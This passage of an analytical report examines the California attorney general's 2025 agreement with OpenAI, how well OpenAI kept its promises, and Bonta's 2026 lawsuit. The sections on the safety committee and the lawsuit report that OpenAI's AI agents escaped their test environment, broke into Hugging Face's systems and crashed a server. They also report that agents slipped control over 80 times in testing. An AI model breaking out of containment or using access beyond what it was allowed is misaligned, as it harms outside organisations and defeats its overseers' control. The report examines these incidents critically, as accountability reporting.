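The agreement is a contract that Bonta can enforce. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and under paragraph 27 neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But the agreement states no penalty for breaking a promise. If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, for example, Bonta would have to ask a judge to order the company to publish it.

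The memorandum may also limit whom Bonta could sue. It defines the parties as the attorney general and the nonprofit, and paragraph 23 applies its terms only to them. But many of the promises concern the PBC, so Bonta's clearest claim would be against the nonprofit for failing to make the PBC comply. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit.

Bonta's promise not to object is conditional. Under paragraphs 22 and 28, he relied on the information OpenAI gave him, including that the deal was fair to the nonprofit, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI left out a material fact, he would no longer be bound by the promise. But undoing the recapitalization would be very difficult once Microsoft, employees and other investors held the new shares, so a court might prefer a narrower remedy, such as more shares for the nonprofit.

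Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a statement of no objection on October 28, with conditions on control, safety, directors and advance notice that closely match California's. Not For Private Gain later compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph. Only California's covers the location of OpenAI's headquarters and the charitable assets held in the state.

### What the nonprofit received

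The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the PBC, a stake OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but it gave no timetable, and Bonta did not make the spending a condition.

The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. It pays out if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the price. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares that could be. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favoring speed, even though the nonprofit's safety committee might need to slow the company down.

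In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Whether this was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In 2023, the nonprofit's direct stake was reportedly about 2 percent, which would be worth only $10 billion at the PBC's 2025 valuation of about $500 billion. The caps would have mattered if OpenAI became far more valuable. Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates to describe a future in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, most of that would have gone to the nonprofit and less than 1 percent to Microsoft. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus the value of the warrant.

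The nonprofit therefore gained a great deal of money in the ordinary case but gave up much more in the extreme case, where OpenAI reaches the caps. That is an odd choice for a charity founded because its creators thought the extreme case was possible. As Lovely argued, investors had little reason to fight to remove the caps unless they also thought OpenAI might reach them.

Critics disagreed about what a fair price would have been. In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025 when OpenAI was proposing a $100 billion stake, Robert Weissman argued that the nonprofit should get at least the difference between OpenAI's value without the caps and its value with them. The test is sensible, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth with the caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz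 estimated that hundreds of billions of dollars in value was being transferred away from the nonprofit. He thought a fair deal would have given it more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Part of his argument, that control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent, is less convincing because the nonprofit kept much of its control.

OpenAI says independent financial advisors advised the nonprofit's board, and Jennings hired Moelis to analyze the transaction. Aguilar and Bracy probably went too far when they later wrote that "no independent appraiser confirmed" that the nonprofit received fair value. But neither Moelis nor the board's advisors have published a valuation, so the public cannot check whether $130 billion was enough.

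### Reactions to the deal

Some of OpenAI's critics were pleasantly surprised. Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but said it was still contrary to the charitable mission. Under the original proposal, the nonprofit's stake would reportedly have been worth about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, also found the outcome better than he expected. He thought the overlap between the boards mattered somewhat less because the nonprofit's directors still owed a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce. Delaware Senator Chris Coons said he was "thrilled" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

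EyesOnOpenAI was much less happy. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the overlapping boards. Aguilar said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to keep fighting and called the agreement "hastily arranged", although it followed a long investigation.

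Lovely raised a better legal objection, citing experts who told him that the law should have allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI proved it would advance the mission. Bonta made no such finding in the memorandum. He accepted that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit and obtained protections for the mission, which is a lower standard. The new structure is clearly better for the mission than the December 2024 plan, but it is hard to argue that it improves on the one OpenAI already had, in which the nonprofit managed the company and investors' profits were capped.

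Weissman thought the written terms would make little difference. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, he predicted that the nonprofit would leave its powers "dormant", and he again asked the attorneys general to dissolve it. He told reporters that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. It had come closest in 2023, when it tried and failed to fire Altman. The memorandum gives the nonprofit's directors stronger written powers over safety than the December plan would have, but it does not ensure that they will use those powers against the company, whose board most of them also sit on.

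## Whether the promises held, and the state's 2026 lawsuit

Bonta said in October 2025 that his office would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, a promise that Not For Private Gain welcomed. His office has published little about what it saw, so most of the public scrutiny has come from critics. Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement paragraph by paragraph in September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card* followed in October, a year after the deal. EyesOnOpenAI evidently wrote it, since the report describes the coalition's May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own.

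OpenAI has kept most of the promises that outsiders can easily check, with the possible exception of the annual report. Many of the others concern private contracts and meetings, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept them. The table shows the status of the promises in early December 2026.

| Paragraph | Promise | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headquarters stay in California | Met | OpenAI is still based in San Francisco |
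| 2 | The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock | Met | The nonprofit still held the stock in September |
| 4 | The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter | Met | The charter is on OpenAI's website |
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety | Disputed | The rule is in the PBC's charter, but critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| 11 | The safety committee can delay or halt models | Met | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay |
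| 12 | OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teens and others | Disputed | OpenAI added protections, but lawsuits call them inadequate |
| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit staff and resources | Not publicly known | The contract is private |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Met | Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026 |
| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent | Disputed | Several have business ties to OpenAI |
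| 16 | Independent directors run three PBC committees | Not publicly known | OpenAI has not confirmed who sits on them |
| 17 | The PBC publishes an annual report | Possibly broken | No report seems to have appeared |
| 18 | OpenAI's leaders meet Bonta's office | Not publicly known | Neither side has described any meetings |
| 19 | Bonta gets notice of major changes | Not publicly known | No event requiring notice has come to light |
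| 21 | Directors on both boards take annual training | Not publicly known | OpenAI has not confirmed it |

### Headquarters, the annual report and a stock offering

The headquarters promise was the easiest to check. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a political disclosure form that its operating company signed in January, lists an address on 3rd Street in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain found no sign of a move by September.

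The most likely breach concerns the annual report. Paragraph 17 sets no date for it, but if the first year began with the recapitalization, the report was due by October 28, 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and none seems to have come out since. OpenAI could argue that any report published before the end of 2026 counts as annual. Missing the date by a few weeks would be a minor breach, and OpenAI could fix it by publishing the report. But the report is the only regular account of the PBC's progress that OpenAI must give the public, and Not For Private Gain had listed eight topics for it to cover, including what OpenAI thinks "safety and security" means and how the safety committee learns of incidents.

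OpenAI is also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Under paragraph 19 of the agreement, it would owe Bonta advance notice only if the offering also involved a change that the paragraph lists, such as a material cut in Class N rights. That could well happen, because companies often rewrite their charters before going public. Bonta would not have to publish the notice, so the public may not hear of it in time to object.

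### The second nonprofit-only director

Christiano is known for his AI safety research. He and Zico Kolter are the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment last-minute, which is a little harsh, since OpenAI still had seven weeks. The report card is right that the appointment changed little about the overlap between the boards, because nine directors still owe duties to both organizations.

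Paragraph 14 promises that a "current" director will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify and OpenAI missed the deadline. Delaware's version avoids this problem by requiring at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Even the report card counts the promise as met, and Bonta has no obvious reason to insist on the stricter reading, since a newcomer who knows AI safety is probably more useful to the nonprofit than an existing director who had left the PBC's board.

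OpenAI's other new directors did less to strengthen the nonprofit's independence. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. The report card also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit showed that Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras.

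None of this clearly breaks paragraph 15, which lets the PBC's board decide which of its members are independent. But if the board still counts D'Angelo as independent after that contract, its test for independence is weak.

### Whether the safety committee acted

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers comes from Kolter, its chair. He testified in May 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more information had caused other delays, and Kolter reported no pushback from the company. This testimony counts against Weissman's prediction that the nonprofit would not use its powers. But it is weak evidence about the agreement, because the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. The committee is older than the memorandum, so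 either request could predate it.

A more serious challenge to the promises came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed this kind of testing three days later.

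Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. It had the authority to intervene, since paragraph 9 covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. Its right to information is weaker, since paragraph 10 gives the chair only the safety information that the PBC's board receives. If managers told neither board, they may not have broken that paragraph. OpenAI has since announced that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

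Not For Private Gain calls the incident a possible breach of paragraph 8, which says directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The suspicion is reasonable but would be difficult to prove. The rule governs what directors take into account, and a bad decision by staff does not show that any director put profit ahead of safety.

The California Attorney General's memorandum does not require the nonprofit to "properly staff and resource" the committee, although the report card claims it does. Under paragraph 13, the nonprofit has to ask the PBC for staff, so if its board never asked, the PBC broke no promise. Bonta's complaint would then be that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duty to the mission.

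The report card's underlying concern about oversight is valid. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone on staff to help oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that lets a committee of the nonprofit overrule the PBC on safety.

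### The word "safety" in the mission

The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing "safety" from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring, citing a February 2026 Fortune article. The text that changed was probably the mission summary on the nonprofit's annual tax return, which used to refer to AI that safely benefits humanity. The OpenAI Foundation's stated mission is now to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety.

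Paragraph 3 of the memorandum preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time of the recapitalization, not the older wording. A tax return describes a charity's mission but doesn't legally set it, so OpenAI could drop the word from its return without breaking the agreement. Dropping it was still strange at a time when OpenAI was promising two attorneys general that safety would come first. The OpenAI Charter, which the PBC must publish, still lists long-term safety among its principles.

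According to the report card's summary, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the change. In the report card's longer account, the closures span about two years, so at least some probably came before the agreement. The agreement does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

### The coalition's letter of May 2026

EyesOnOpenAI had already written to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal. Its letter, described in Economic Security Project's May 6 press release *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), relied on evidence from the Musk trial. The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they personally stood to gain, and that nobody had fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets. It also cited Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella, which it thought raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

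The coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, with the nonprofit receiving whatever it was owed. It also asked Bonta to review whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the memorandum were good enough to prevent conflicts of interest.

The valuation is the stronger request, because neither Bonta nor OpenAI has published one. It would still be needed after a stock offering. The market would price the nonprofit's shares, which Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September, but not the nonprofit's surrendered right to profits above the caps. Bonta would probably have to pay for the valuation, though, since the memorandum makes the nonprofit cover his experts' costs only for transactions that require notice.

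Orson Aguilar made the most legally important accusation, that evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. Material omissions would release Bonta from his promise not to object. But the press release does not identify anything OpenAI knew that Bonta didn't. His office may already have seen embarrassing messages that the public first learned about at a trial.

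Bonta does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. The trial did not undo the recapitalization. The nonprofit still had the same powers over the PBC in September.

### The 2026 investigation

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in early September 2026. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a Politico report. He also said he was watching whether the wider AI industry obeyed state law on consumer protection, data security and several other subjects.

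On October 1, Bonta announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI the day before (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His later complaint also gives the date as September 30, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Bonta sued less than seven weeks later, on November 16. By then, OpenAI no longer faced the investors' deadline that had given it a reason to negotiate over its restructuring.

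### The lawsuit

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community at large.

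The complaint presents the July incident as part of a pattern. According to Bonta, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents "over 80 times during testing". That number is alarming, but the incidents may vary widely in seriousness. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about all of them.

He accuses the company of stonewalling more generally, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company may have legitimate reasons to redact documents about security weaknesses or to dispute a subpoena's scope. But the attorney general's office is an obvious place to send such documents in confidence, and OpenAI has not publicly explained why it could not.

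Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. He also wants each defendant to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the judge instead counted every customer OpenAI misled. Reports differ on what else Bonta is seeking. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes repayment to people and organizations that lost money, while Headwaters Wire lists disgorgement, which would make OpenAI hand over its gains.

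In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

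There is some truth in that complaint. Not For Private Gain reports that Anthropic and Meta have also had models gain unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Other companies also share OpenAI's weak monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But the fact that other companies have the same problems does little to rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

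### Why the suit does not depend on the agreement

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not the charity law behind the 2025 investigation. Its introduction does not mention the memorandum, and Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for Bonta, is not among the lawyers listed on the complaint. Even if the complaint mentions the memorandum elsewhere as background, Bonta can win on both legal grounds without proving that OpenAI broke it.

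This choice has advantages for Bonta. Consumer law provides penalties and applies directly to the PBC, which ran the tests but is arguably not a party to the memorandum. The memorandum gives OpenAI no defense, because it does not cover other litigation.

The case may leave the most important questions about the agreement unanswered. A judge could decide that OpenAI misled the public without examining whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings or whether the directors considered only the mission. Bonta is also suing the nonprofit that is meant to supervise the company, but not for failing to supervise it. Any penalties the nonprofit had to pay would come from the charitable assets his office protects.

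The lawsuit and the memorandum overlap most on disclosure. Paragraph 18 of the memorandum commits OpenAI to giving Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" in connection with their regular meetings. If OpenAI withheld details of its losses of control, as Bonta alleges, it may have broken that promise too. He could bring a separate claim under the memorandum in the same court.

No court had ruled on Bonta's allegations by early December. The lawsuit was less than three weeks old, and California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.
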